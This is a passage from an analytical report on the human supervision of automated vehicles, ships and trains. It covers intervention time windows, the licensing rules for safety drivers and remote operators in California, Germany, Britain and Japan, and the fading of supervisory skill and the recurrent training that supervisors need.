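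The curve is nearly useless for a driver because it assumes no chance of success at one minute, and most road emergencies are over long before then. SPAR-H has the same problem. It starts from a probability of 0.01 that a crew gets a diagnosis wrong. Extra time reduces this tenfold, but only if the crew has more than 30 minutes, so a driver with three times as long as she needs would get no reduction.

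On the open sea, the time available to intervene may be long enough to fall within the curve's range. But the curve's values are for a trained crew with alarms and written emergency procedures, not for one remote operator trying to work out why an automated ship has changed course. Shipping could use the same method of breaking a task into steps and asking what could go wrong at each, but the probabilities would have to come from simulator trials with ships' operators.

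### Not relying on early action

Nuclear regulators mostly avoid having to decide how quickly an operator can respond. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects automatic systems to deal with any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes, and to keep the plant safe for that long without operator action. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association has a similar rule for reactors, but its 30 minutes start when the fault occurs, while ONR's start when the operators learn of it. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere on the site.

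ONR calls the 30 minutes a design principle, and the figure did not come from timing operators. ONR's premise is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand what is happening. Crews can often act sooner. In a simulator study for NRC, 24 groups of operators from three utilities went through ten exercises, and their response times generally fell within the intervals that a draft American design standard allowed. ONR lets analysts use best estimates of response time when they calculate a plant's overall risk.

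The rule also does not forbid early action. Operators may start a safety system by hand or restore one that has failed, but the design should stop them from switching off a system that is working correctly. Supervisors in transport usually have more freedom, since both the BMW driver and the ship's remote operator can override the automation. They can therefore cause an accident by intervening when nothing was wrong. The miss probability does not include such accidents, so a full estimate of the supervisor's value would have to subtract them.

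ONR accepts that 30 minutes may be too cautious for a crane driver, because the driver is already controlling the load, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right action is always to stop. An attendant with an emergency stop button on a slow shuttle meets most of these conditions. A Level 3 driver watching a film does not, because he isn't engaged in the task when the alarm comes, and stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may be the wrong response.

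The principle of giving the machine the urgent work also applies to transport, as in the automatic stop under UN Regulation No. 157, but the half-hour for diagnosis does not. A reactor's safety systems can cool the core while the crew works out what is wrong, but a car on a motorway can't keep its situation stable for 30 minutes while the driver does the same.

### Tenfold credit for answering an alarm

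Engineers at chemical plants and oil refineries commonly use a rule that is easier to apply, which assumes that having an operator close a valve when an alarm sounds reduces the risk by a factor of no more than ten. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, applies this limit to ordinary safety alarms.

HSE allows a reduction beyond this limit if the company designs and manages the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment as a safety instrumented system, under a more demanding standard. The definition of a *Safety Related Alarm* from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, specifies at least SIL 1 for such a system. The whole function, including the sensor, alarm, operator and valve, must fail on average less than once in ten demands, so even a perfect operator could not make up for a sensor that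 failed too often.

Not all practitioners follow the rule. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* reports that some give an operator's response no credit, while others claim a risk reduction of more than a factor of ten. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for checking whether the usual credit is justified for a particular response. The tool estimates how long the operator needs to respond to the alarm, decide and act, then adjusts for conditions that affect performance.

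In the worked example, supervisors with about 6 seconds to intervene reduce harmful failures tenfold. With 20 seconds they reduce them fiftyfold, but an assessor following the ordinary process-industry rule would still credit them with only a tenfold reduction, and so would estimate one harmful failure in 100,000 hours instead of one in 500,000. The tenfold limit seems a sensible starting point for a transport regulator with no good measurements, provided that the alarm is independent of the failure. In a refinery, a separate sensor can raise the alarm when the control system fails, but a car whose perception software has missed a pedestrian may have nothing else to warn the driver.

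Supervisors who have too little time cannot reduce the risk even tenfold. In the example, they reduce it by a factor of about six when they have 5 seconds, and by a factor of two when they have 3 seconds.

### Controllability in cars

The road vehicle standard ISO 26262 rates each hazard on how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily people could avoid it. The standard credits people through the third rating, called *controllability*. The three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D.

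Controllability has four classes, usually with these meanings:

- C0: controllable in general
- C1: at least 99% of drivers or other road users can avoid harm
- C2: at least 90% can
- C3: fewer than 90% can

For a potentially fatal hazard in a common situation, C3 leads to ASIL D, C2 to ASIL C and C1 to ASIL B, so a designer who can count on the driver faces less strict requirements. In the worked example, supervisors with 5 seconds succeed 83% of the time, which is C3. With 10 or 20 seconds they reach C2. They never reach C1, because 2% of them do not respond, which is more than C1 allows.

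Engineers often have to choose a controllability class by judgement, even though the classes are defined by percentages. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), which classifies the hazards of motors built into a car's wheels, identifies measuring controllability quantitatively as a particular concern. By the same reasoning as for failure-free driving, showing with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers would succeed takes a test in which all 29 of 29 drivers succeed. Showing 99% takes 299 drivers, again with no failures. A simulator study with 30 participants can therefore support C2 at best.

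Controllability is the method from established safety engineering that best fits road vehicles. It covers ordinary drivers who have seconds to react, and its classes would be easy to adapt for a safety driver. However, the standard assumes a driver who is fit to drive, holds a licence and takes due care. A Level 3 driver can meet these conditions and still be looking at a screen. Unless the designer has evidence that such a driver will take over in time, the cautious choice is C3, which does not count on the driver to prevent harm.

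Controllability ratings also apply only to malfunctions, not to the perception errors that ISO 21448 covers. A good rating for a steering fault, which the driver feels as a pull on the wheel, gives little reason to expect the same driver to notice a pedestrian the software has missed. NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, compared the approach behind these ratings with that of ISO 21448 for a generic Level 3 motorway system that keeps its lane and changes lanes.

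## What licences for supervisors require

Regulators who rely on a supervisor usually ask for a licence, but "licence" can mean four kinds of permission. A person can hold a licence to drive or navigate. An endorsement or certificate can limit that person to one type of vehicle or one route. A company can hold a licence to run a service, and a vehicle can have a permit to use the road, the track or the sea. Describing a driverless shuttle as "fully licensed" is therefore not very informative without specifying which of these it had.

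The state grants a *personal licence* after examining a person's knowledge and practical skill, usually with a medical check, and can later withdraw it. The licence is evidence that the supervisor is competent in the parts of the job that the examination covered.

An *endorsement* covers particular equipment or a particular place. The state or an employer issues it, and the issuer can normally withdraw it. An endorsement supports the premise that the person can correct the failures of the particular system they supervise. For instance, a train driver who knows a line will notice sooner that the train is going too fast for the next curve.

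For a *company's operating licence*, the regulator examines staffing, finances, insurance and procedures, and can suspend the service if they are poor. The premise that the supervisor has time to act depends heavily on this licence, because the company decides how many vehicles each supervisor handles, how long shifts last and how reliable the data link is.

A *vehicle permit* covers the machine's controls, its fallback and the conditions it may operate in. The authority that granted the permit can restrict or revoke it. The permit supports the premises that a supervisor can correct the vehicle and has time to do so, since a supervisor in a control room can stop a vehicle only if it has a remote stop. The tests required for the permit may also show how often the software needs human help.

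### California's three kinds of supervisor

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines three supervisory jobs. A test driver, or safety driver, sits in the driver's seat and must be able to take over immediately. A remote driver controls the vehicle directly from a distance. A remote assistant only advises the vehicle, sets it a new goal or tells it to seek a minimal risk condition. An assistant who advises a car to go around a parked lorry is therefore not driving, even if the advice is wrong.

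Test drivers need a DMV permit as well as an ordinary driving licence. They must have held a valid licence for the previous three years and have no more than one violation point. They must not have been at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone, or been convicted of drunk or drugged driving in the previous ten years. The company must also certify that they have completed its training programme.

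Remote drivers need their own DMV permit and must meet the same standards for their driving record. They must hold the class of licence and any endorsements that the vehicle requires. The company trains and certifies them for each type of remote-driving task. Those who drive heavy commercial vehicles must also meet federal standards for commercial drivers, including limits on working hours.

The rules for remote assistants are much lighter. An assistant needs a valid driving licence, but no DMV permit, minimum driving experience or clean record. The company must also certify the assistant for each type of request, which means that the company, not an authority, judges the person ready. The DMV originally proposed a permit for assistants too, but dropped the idea. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the permit exists to strengthen oversight of driving records,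 and that assistants do not perform the driving task. The department also thought permits would be a needless burden for a job with frequent staff turnover.

In practice the company enforces the requirements for all three groups. It must immediately remove anyone who no longer meets them, and it can reinstate that person once it has verified that they do again. Test drivers and remote drivers must be in a programme through which the DMV notifies employers about changes to a driver's record. The rules do not require this for assistants.

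In California, one permit covers both the company and its vehicles. A manufacturer's testing permit lasts two years, requires proof that the company can pay $5 million in damages, and covers only vehicles that the company has listed individually, with their software versions. The company must also describe its safety case. For driverless vehicles, this includes what triggers a request for help, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum delays on the link between vehicle and assistant. The company must describe how it tested that its operations can cope with those delays. These requirements bear most directly on the intervention window, but they set no maximum response time or delay.

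The DMV can suspend or revoke a company's permit. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that this was the only formal sanction under the old rules, and that the department had used it against Pony.AI and Cruise. The DMV can now also reduce a fleet's size, hours or area of operation, or order a test driver back into the vehicle.

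### SB 1246

California's Senate Bill 1246 (SB 1246), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2028. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a remote driver must then be in the United States and hold a licence that is valid for driving in California, of the appropriate class and with any required endorsements. The licence does not have to be from an American state. Until the law takes effect, companies can place remote staff abroad, because the DMV told the California Assembly Transportation Committee that it considers a foreign driving licence valid.

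The legislature justified the location rule by the risk of longer communication delays. Its findings apply this reasoning to anyone who gives remote input to a moving vehicle, which would include assistants, but the binding section covers only drivers. An earlier version of the bill, which the California Assembly Transportation Committee analysed, would have required assistants, too, to be in the United States and hold a Californian licence. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the two jobs are vastly different and that requiring a Californian licence was arbitrary. The change matters to Waymo, whose remote advisers live in other countries, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026).

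Most of the law concerns the company. The company must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions it expects at once, and enough staff to respond "immediately" to every request for support. It must also send a technician when a vehicle is stuck or an emergency official asks for one. A court can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each failure to meet the dispatch rules, and up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

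These time limits are for clearing stopped cars out of the way of ambulances and fire engines. An existing rule, which SB 1246 keeps, requires companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. A 30-second response may be quick enough to move a stopped car, but it would be far too slow to prevent a collision.

### Germany, Great Britain and Japan

German law calls the supervisor of a driverless vehicle its *technical supervisor* (Technische Aufsicht), a person who can switch off the automation and approve manoeuvres. The road traffic act (StVG) leaves urgent tasks to the vehicle. Fischer (2025) quotes its rule that if a vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself and propose manoeuvres to the supervisor. For example, if a van blocks a lane beside a solid line, the car would stop and propose crossing the line.

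The ordinance that implements the act, the AFGBV, requires a supervisor to have a driving licence, training on the vehicle and technical knowledge, such as that shown by an engineering degree. It also covers approval of the vehicle and its operating area, and the duties of the manufacturer and the vehicle's keeper (text on Verkehrslexikon). Bitkom, the German digital industry association, proposes in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that one central body should approve operating areas nationwide, and that the rules on technical supervision should be made practical for larger fleets.

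Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 licenses the organisation that oversees a vehicle travelling with no user in charge, meaning that nobody aboard has to be ready to drive. This *licensed operator* is responsible for detecting problems and responding to them. It must show good repute, sound finances and competence, and the vehicle needs a separate authorisation. The Act leaves the detail to regulations and does not itself create a personal licence for control-room staff.

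Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023. The operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, the body that oversees the local police, and must appoint a supervisor who monitors the vehicle remotely or rides in it. The supervisor does not need a driving licence, because Japanese law does not treat supervising as driving.

These jurisdictions seem to disagree about what a supervisor is for. California selects its remote drivers by driving record, Germany looks for people who understand the machine, and Japan relies on the operator to choose and train someone suitable. The German and Japanese approaches make sense if the vehicle can reliably stop by itself, because the supervisor then mostly has to decide what happens next. They would be much harder to defend if the supervisor had to prevent a collision within five seconds.

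### Trains and ships

Directive 2007/59/EC requires European train drivers to hold a licence and a certificate. A national authority issues the licence after checking the driver's health, psychological fitness and general professional knowledge. The driver keeps it when changing jobs. The employer issues the certificate, which lists the lines and rolling stock the driver may use and expires when the driver leaves that employer. The authority can withdraw the licence, and the employer must suspend or withdraw the certificate if the driver is no longer competent for a listed line or train.

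The directive defines a train driver as someone capable of driving trains and authorised to do so. The definition does not mention a cab, so it can include a person who drives from a control centre. The division into a licence and a certificate would suit remote drivers well, because the employer could add the remote-control equipment to the certificate. But the directive was written for drivers in cabs, and a licence obtained under it is not evidence that someone can judge a train's speed on a screen or respond properly when the picture freezes. The directive also lets member states exempt metro drivers, although unattended trains are most common on metros.

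Ships' officers hold certificates of competency under the STCW training convention. Examiners test knowledge of navigation and collision rules, and candidates need time at sea and a medical certificate. Officers on tankers and some other types of ship need further certificates. A state can suspend the certificates it issues.

STCW applies to seafarers serving on board, so it does not automatically cover someone who controls a ship from an office. The MASS Code calls for equivalent qualifications, and its chapter 14 allows STCW standards to be considered for remote roles. This gives national administrations a good deal of freedom to decide how a navigation officer's certificate should apply to a job ashore.

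The classification society DNV, which sets technical standards for ships, has filled part of the gap with a competence standard for control-centre operators and a recommended scheme for certifying them. An employer or a flag state can ask for this certificate, but it does not replace the one the law requires. Britain's Workboat Code, which covers boats under 24 metres, has an annex on remotely operated unmanned vessels. Under the annex, the qualifications of the people ashore are part of the boat's approval.

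| Supervisor | Personal licence | Link to a system or route | Company | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California test driver | Driving licence for 3 years, clean record, DMV permit | Company's training programme | DMV permit | Company lists it for its permit |
| California remote driver | As above, with the right class of licence | Company approves each type of task | DMV permit | Company lists it for its permit |
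| California remote assistant | Any valid driving licence | Company approves each type of request | DMV permit | Company lists it for its permit |
| German technical supervisor | Technical qualification and driving licence | Training on the vehicle | Keeper has legal duties | Approval of vehicle and operating area |
| British operator's staff | None under the 2024 Act itself | Depends on regulations and the operator | Operator's licence | Authorisation |
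| Japanese Level 4 supervisor | No driving licence needed | Operator's training | Prefectural permit | Government approval |
| EU train driver | National licence | Employer's certificate for lines and rolling stock | Safety certificate | Authorisation |
| Ship's officer | STCW certificate | Extra certificates for some ship types | Safety management document | Ship's certificates |
| Remote operator under the MASS Code | Qualifications at least equal to STCW | Training in remote operations | Certificate for the control centre, ship by ship | Certificate for the automated ship |

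### Does the licence show that a supervisor is competent?

An ordinary driving test does not measure the ways supervisors fail, which are responding to a failure slowly or not at all. The candidate drives for perhaps 40 minutes, with an examiner alongside and every reason to concentrate. The test does not require the candidate to sit idle for two hours and then respond to an alarm within five seconds, or to judge a gap from a delayed camera picture.

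A clean driving record may be slightly better evidence. California's limits on points and convictions could exclude some people who would miss alarms because they drink or take risks, but they would not prevent the lapses of attention that everyone has.

The most relevant evidence in California comes from the companies' own assessments. These must be able to show whether a person is ready for a specific type of task, which is more than a driving test does. But the California DMV text sets no pass mark or maximum response time, and the company that designs the assessment also needs staff to pass it. A company could pool tests of many employees to reach the roughly 150 tests needed to support a 2% miss probability, but the regulator would then have an average for the group and little evidence about any one employee.

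Someone designing a licence for remote supervisors would probably start with what makes the job different. Recommendations for remote drivers in Germany, for example, include a separate check that the candidate can recognise relevant information on a screen. An examiner could also cut the video link during a test drive, or let a simulator run normally for an hour before introducing a fault.

The Californian legislature argued that remote staff need to understand the state's traffic laws, which is a reason to require remote assistants to hold a local licence. An assistant who misreads an unfamiliar sign could give bad advice. But a company course could teach the same rules, and many visitors drive legally in California on foreign licences. Communication delay is a weaker reason to ban control rooms abroad. A control room in Tijuana is much closer to San Diego than one in Boston, and a limit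 on the measured delay would address the problem directly.

A navigation officer's certificate is better evidence of supervisory skill than a driving licence. Officers already spend much of a watch monitoring an autopilot and radar, so their examinations and sea time cover some of what a remote operator does. They also usually have longer to act than drivers. But the certificate is designed for officers on a bridge, who can feel the ship roll and look out of the window.

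### Who answers for a failure

Licences are also useful because they settle in advance who is liable, so a victim or an insurer knows whom to turn to. A supervisor who could lose their livelihood also has some incentive to stay alert. In California, test drivers must obey traffic law even while the software is driving. If no driver is aboard, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. But the California Assembly Transportation Committee points out that the notice carries no specified penalty, whereas a human driver would be fined and could eventually lose their licence.

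In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human often takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

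A defender of licensing can reply that the law can place liability on parties other than the supervisor. Under Britain's 2024 Act, a person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself. The penalties in SB 1246 apply to manufacturers. A company licence suits this approach because the company sets shift lengths and the number of vehicles per operator, and can change them if it is liable for the results. A personal licence can still be used to hold individuals responsible for things they control, such as turning up drunk.

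That reply works only if regulators divide liability this way. Elish's objection remains strong where a rule makes a person liable for everything the vehicle does and leaves them no realistic time to act. Punishing people who respond too slowly would not give them more time. It could also make an accident look like one person's fault and so reduce the pressure on the company to fix the design.

### Licensing the machine

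*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate et al., 2016), written for the American military, develops the idea of licensing the machine itself. An adaptive system keeps changing as it learns, so a single approval can soon be out of date. Tate and colleagues proposed licences for particular tasks and conditions, which an authority could widen as evidence accumulated, much as a trainee surgeon takes on harder operations with less supervision.

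Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system's behaviour into three layers, which helps to show what such an examination could cover. The lowest layer contains fast reactions, such as keeping the vehicle in its lane. The middle layer contains explicit rules, like those in a highway code. The top layer contains general principles for cases where the rules conflict or do not cover the situation, such as deciding whether to cross a solid line to avoid a child. Existing engineering methods suit the reactions best, while the rules are closest to what a driver's theory test covers. Pfotenhauer and colleagues (2026) have also proposed examining the machine as a driver is examined.

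California partly does this with staged permits. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer first tests with a safety driver, then without a driver, and only then applies to operate commercially. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Manufacturers must also report each time a test driver took over because of a system failure. The DMV stopped collecting reports of all disengagements because they included routine and precautionary ones. The new reports should better reflect how often the software needs a driver to intervene, although they could omit errors that neither the software nor the driver noticed.

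The mileage requirements are too low to show statistically that a vehicle injures people as rarely as human drivers do. Even 500,000 miles without an injury would show, with 95% confidence, only that the vehicle causes fewer than one injury per 167,000 miles. In the American figures that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers have about one reported injury per 1.3 million miles. A safety driver is also aboard in the first phase, so a clean record is partly due to the driver.

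The main objection to a driving test for machines is that human driving tests rely on abilities that examiners don't check. By the same formula as for failure-free testing, 40 minutes without a serious mistake shows only that a driver makes fewer than about 4.5 of them an hour. Examiners accept so little evidence because they already know a lot about the candidate. A 17-year-old has spent her life learning to recognise people, objects and danger, so she doesn't have to prove that she would recognise a child in a dinosaur costume as a child. She also has a reason to drive safely, because she doesn't want to die. A neural network could drive the same route perfectly without that knowledge or motive.

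An examiner could test for these abilities explicitly. Machines are easier to test than people in some ways, because software can go through thousands of simulated scenarios without tiring, and a result for one copy applies to every identical copy. But someone has to think of the scenarios, and the simulation has to resemble the road closely enough for the results to apply there.

Governments also know roughly how often licensed drivers crash, because millions of people have passed a driving test and then driven for decades. No new automated system has a comparable record. Waymo is building one for its own software, though each major update makes the miles driven before it weaker evidence of the software's safety.

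## Initial and recurrent training, and how supervisory skill fades

A software update can make a supervisor's training out of date by changing the system they learned to supervise. Skills also fade while the automation does the work. A licence shows at most what someone could do on the day of the test, so its value a year later depends on their training and practice since then.

### What a supervisor has to learn

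Ordinary drivers and ship's officers already know how to steer, slow down and follow the rules, but a supervisor also has to know the automation's limits. Merriman, Revell and Plant developed a training package on these limits for drivers of automated cars, because a driver who misunderstands what the car can do may switch the automation on where it isn't safe. Supervisors need to know more than the list of approved conditions. For example, a safety driver whose car is approved for rain would also want to know if it tends to brake late in heavy spray.

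Supervisors also need to recognise failures, including those that set off no alarm. For example, a frozen video feed of an empty road looks the same as a live one, so a remote operator has to learn to check that the feed is live.

Someone who has been doing something else must rebuild a picture of the scene before acting. *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, from the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, introduces a routine for this called CHAT ("check, assess and takeover"). The order matters because a driver who grabs the wheel before looking could swerve into a car in the next lane.

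Learning when not to intervene may be the hardest part of the training. The California DMV expects test drivers to monitor the surroundings, the response of the steering and brakes, and the automation's reactions to its environment. A driver can judge those reactions only if she knows how the automation normally behaves. If the car slows for no obvious reason, it may have detected a cyclist she can't see, in which case pressing the accelerator would be a mistake.

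Existing driving tests cover little of the skill needed to supervise an automated car. To help licensing bodies decide what a new test should assess, Dutch researchers put eight professional driving assessors in a car that only appeared to drive itself. The assessors thought aloud while supervising it and responding to takeover requests.

### California's curriculum

The 2026 rules from California DMV list what companies must teach but set no minimum number of hours. A test driver's course has three parts:

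1. The driver learns about the automation, partly behind the wheel with an experienced driver who explains what it can and can't do. This instructor must meet the same licence and driving-record conditions as other test drivers, and must have developed skill with the company's system.
2. The driver takes defensive driving training, which includes practice in recovering from hazardous situations.
3. The company matches the instruction to the driver's experience with that type of automation and to how mature the system is. A sensible company would presumably keep novices away from early prototypes.

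Remote drivers and remote assistants go through a different sequence. They first learn how the automation works, how to use the remote tools, and when to pass a problem to someone else. The company assesses them on this, then trains them for a particular type of task, such as guiding a car around a blocked lane. It can then certify them for it, and must keep a record of which tasks each person may do. Remote staff must also be able to stop a vehicle in its path, keep it stopped, and move it as an emergency official directs.

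Certifying people task by task is a good idea, because someone who can guide a car past a parked lorry may not know how to handle a flooded road. But the rules don't list failures that a trainee must experience or require a test with an unannounced one. One company could teach the course with slides and a quiz, while another could spend weeks in a simulator. The DMV would see the difference in the course outlines that companies submit, but the rules give it only a general standard of readiness to judge them by.

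### Which skills fade

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, so they are the best-studied example. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a flight simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of experience, including 623 in the previous year.

Their manual skills held up well. Each pilot flew part of the test without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised this, yet during the arrival phase the pilots strayed off course in just one of 48 assignments. They missed their assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 15% of assignments, compared with 8% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

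The pilots did much worse when they navigated by radio beacon instead of the flight computer. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning a landing by at least two nautical miles. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made no significant navigation errors. Almost all could still operate the beacon equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, which the flight computer normally does for them.

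The researchers also switched off the automatic warnings, without telling the pilots, and introduced three instrument faults. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was or kept following the faulty instrument. When one altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although the cockpit had other working altimeters. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots triggered the stall warning, eight of them at least four times.

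Seven pilots said they practised puzzling instrument readings at least sometimes in their airline's recurrent training. They did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that the practice may cover only a few familiar failures. But with so few pilots, the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit.

The study did not measure skill loss directly, because nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that provides more direct evidence. Researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures, mental calculation and recognition of abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

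Supervising automation differs from stopping work, and people who closely follow what it does may keep more of their skill. In the 747 study, pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This is consistent with close supervision preserving skill, but it could also mean that some pilots are more careful than others.

If the pattern carries over to other transport, a safety driver who rarely touches the wheel will probably still steer well a year later, but she may be slower to work out why the car is behaving oddly. Remote assistants and remote operators of ships often have more time to act than a safety driver does, but they depend more on the skills that fade fastest, because most of their work is diagnosis and judgement.

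### How often supervisors must renew their training

Aviation regulators have long limited how long a pilot can go without practice. Under the American rules that Casner and colleagues describe, a private pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility. The limit is six months for flying on instruments, which relies more on cognitive skills. Airlines and other employers of professional operators have further requirements.

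| Supervisor | Set by the calendar | Set off by absence or change |
|---|---|---|
| European airline pilot | Normally a proficiency check every 6 months | Three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days to carry passengers; extra training after a significant change in equipment or procedures |
| EU train driver | Licence lasts 10 years; checks on lines and rolling stock at least every 3 years | New check after more than a year away from a line; training for new types of train |
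| Ship's officer | STCW certificate renewed every 5 years | Familiarisation with the equipment on joining a ship |
| California test driver | No refresher interval in the training rules | Instruction must suit the maturity of the system |
| California remote staff | No refresher interval in the training rules | Training and certification for each new type of task |

Private owners of Level 3 cars have to do even less training. In Germany they need only an ordinary driving licence, with no course on the automation and no refresher.

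These rules often accept time on the job as practice. For example, an officer can renew an STCW certificate by showing 12 months' sea service in the past five years. On a conventional ship, that is decent evidence of practice, because the officer has spent the time navigating. On a highly automated ship, an officer could collect the same 12 months without ever working out a collision-avoidance manoeuvre. The 747 pilots had flown 623 hours in a year, and 15 of the 16 still made significant errors when navigating without the computer. Regulators would do better to count the failures that supervisors of automation have handled, in service or in a simulator, than the hours they have worked.

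Renewing certificates at fixed intervals can also be impractical. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* (2026) reports that IMO has encouraged flag states to extend the certificates of seafarers who have been unable to renew them because of the situation in the Gulf. A short extension is probably harmless for someone who uses their skills every day, but it would be riskier for a remote operator who has had nothing to do for months.

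Remote ship operators do not yet have a settled renewal cycle of their own, because the MASS Code lets administrations decide how far STCW applies to them. The Nautical Institute expects the mandatory code to enter into force in 2032, after a trial period in which IMO collects feedback on the current version.

### Retraining after a software update

If a company updates its software every month and its supervisors take a refresher course every six months, the system changes six times between courses. An update can mislead a supervisor even if it makes the vehicle safer. Suppose a shuttle bus used to stop for plastic bags, and its supervisors learned to tell it to continue. A new version drives through plastic bags and stops only for objects it classifies as solid. A supervisor who still assumes these stops are false alarms could send the bus into a real obstacle.

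Pilots who move between related aircraft take *differences training*. The American regulator, the FAA, grades the differences from A to E. At level A a pilot can learn the difference from a handout, while level E calls for a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. The system depends on choosing the right level. When Boeing introduced the 737 MAX, pilots of the previous 737 could move to it after a short computer-based course. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically, and Boeing did not describe it in the pilots' operating manual. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after a faulty sensor on each triggered MCAS, killing 346 people in total. The FAA required software changes and simulator training for pilots before the MAX could return to service.

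A transport regulator could ask for a similar grading of each software release. A bug fix that supervisors would never notice might need no training. A change in when the vehicle stops might need a written briefing and a short test, and a new kind of failure might need a simulator session. The California rules have no such step. A company that materially changes its course must send the DMV the new outline within 10 business days, but the training rules don't require it to change the course when the software changes. The DMV already receives the software version of each test vehicle, so it could ask companies to record which version each supervisor has trained on.

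Learned software makes the grading harder. Boeing's engineers knew what MCAS did and could have described it. The developer of a retrained neural network may know that it performs better on average without knowing which situations it now handles differently, and so can't be sure what to tell the supervisors. The developer could find some of the differences by running the old and new versions on the same recorded drives, and turn the largest into training scenarios.

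### Experiments on training

A recent simulator experiment compared three training programmes for 48 novice drivers. The group that practised takeovers, as well as learning about the automation and attitudes to it, benefited most. They looked around more widely, made fewer glances away from the road lasting over two seconds, and steered more smoothly when they took over. Some of these differences were only just statistically significant, so the experiment needs repeating with more people.

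Chen, Guo and Ebnali (2023) compared a written guide, a video and an interactive guide, also in a simulator. Drivers who used the interactive guide steered better during takeovers than those who read the written one. When the automation was less reliable, they also watched the road and the system more than either other group. Car owners usually get a written manual, the format that led to the worst scores on tests of what drivers had learned.

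Both experiments suggest that people learn takeovers better by doing something than by reading about them. However, smoother steering does not necessarily mean a lower miss probability, and neither experiment shows whether the benefit would last a year. A regulator choosing between a six-month and a two-year refresher would need experiments that retest the same people after those intervals.

There is even less evidence on training remote operators. Simulator studies of remote driving seem to have focused on screens, workload and communication delay, not on whether training improves performance or how soon the gains fade. The closest evidence comes from pilots, but they sit in the aircraft they supervise and train far more than most remote staff are likely to.

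None of these studies links recurrent training to fewer real accidents under automation. Airlines check their pilots often and have very few accidents, but they also have two pilots in the cockpit, air traffic control and well-maintained aircraft. Since all airline pilots get recurrent training, there is no untrained group to compare them with.

A road trial comparing supervisors with and without refresher training would have to be very large. If the training halved the rate of harmful failures, a trial with two groups of equal size would need about 75 such failures in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the earlier example with 10 seconds to act, supervisors let through one harmful failure in 360,000 hours. If that is the rate without refresher training, the trial would take 1,000 vehicles running non-stop for four years, and the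 software would keep changing during that time.

Companies could get some evidence much sooner by giving randomly chosen staff more frequent refreshers and comparing their responses to unannounced test alarms with those of other staff. This would measure the probability of a miss under conditions closer to real work, though it would still not count accidents.

### Training people for failures they don't expect

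A company can't wait for dangerous failures to happen in service before it trains supervisors to handle them, so it has to simulate the failures. It must first think of them, which is the same difficulty developers have in finding unknown unsafe scenarios. Trainees also know they are in a simulator and that something is about to go wrong.

Surprise can make it harder even for professionals to follow a procedure they have practised. In one experiment, 20 airline pilots practised recovering from a stall in predictable exercises. They then found it significantly harder to follow the recommended procedure when a stall surprised them than when they expected it. EASA warns that startled pilots may drop well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

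Trainers can make practice less predictable. Another group of 20 airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in a simulator of an aircraft model that most of them did not know. Half repeated the same failures in blocks and knew in advance what would go wrong. The other half practised a varied mixture and knew only that there would be a malfunction. Everyone then faced a surprise test in which one engine lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice.

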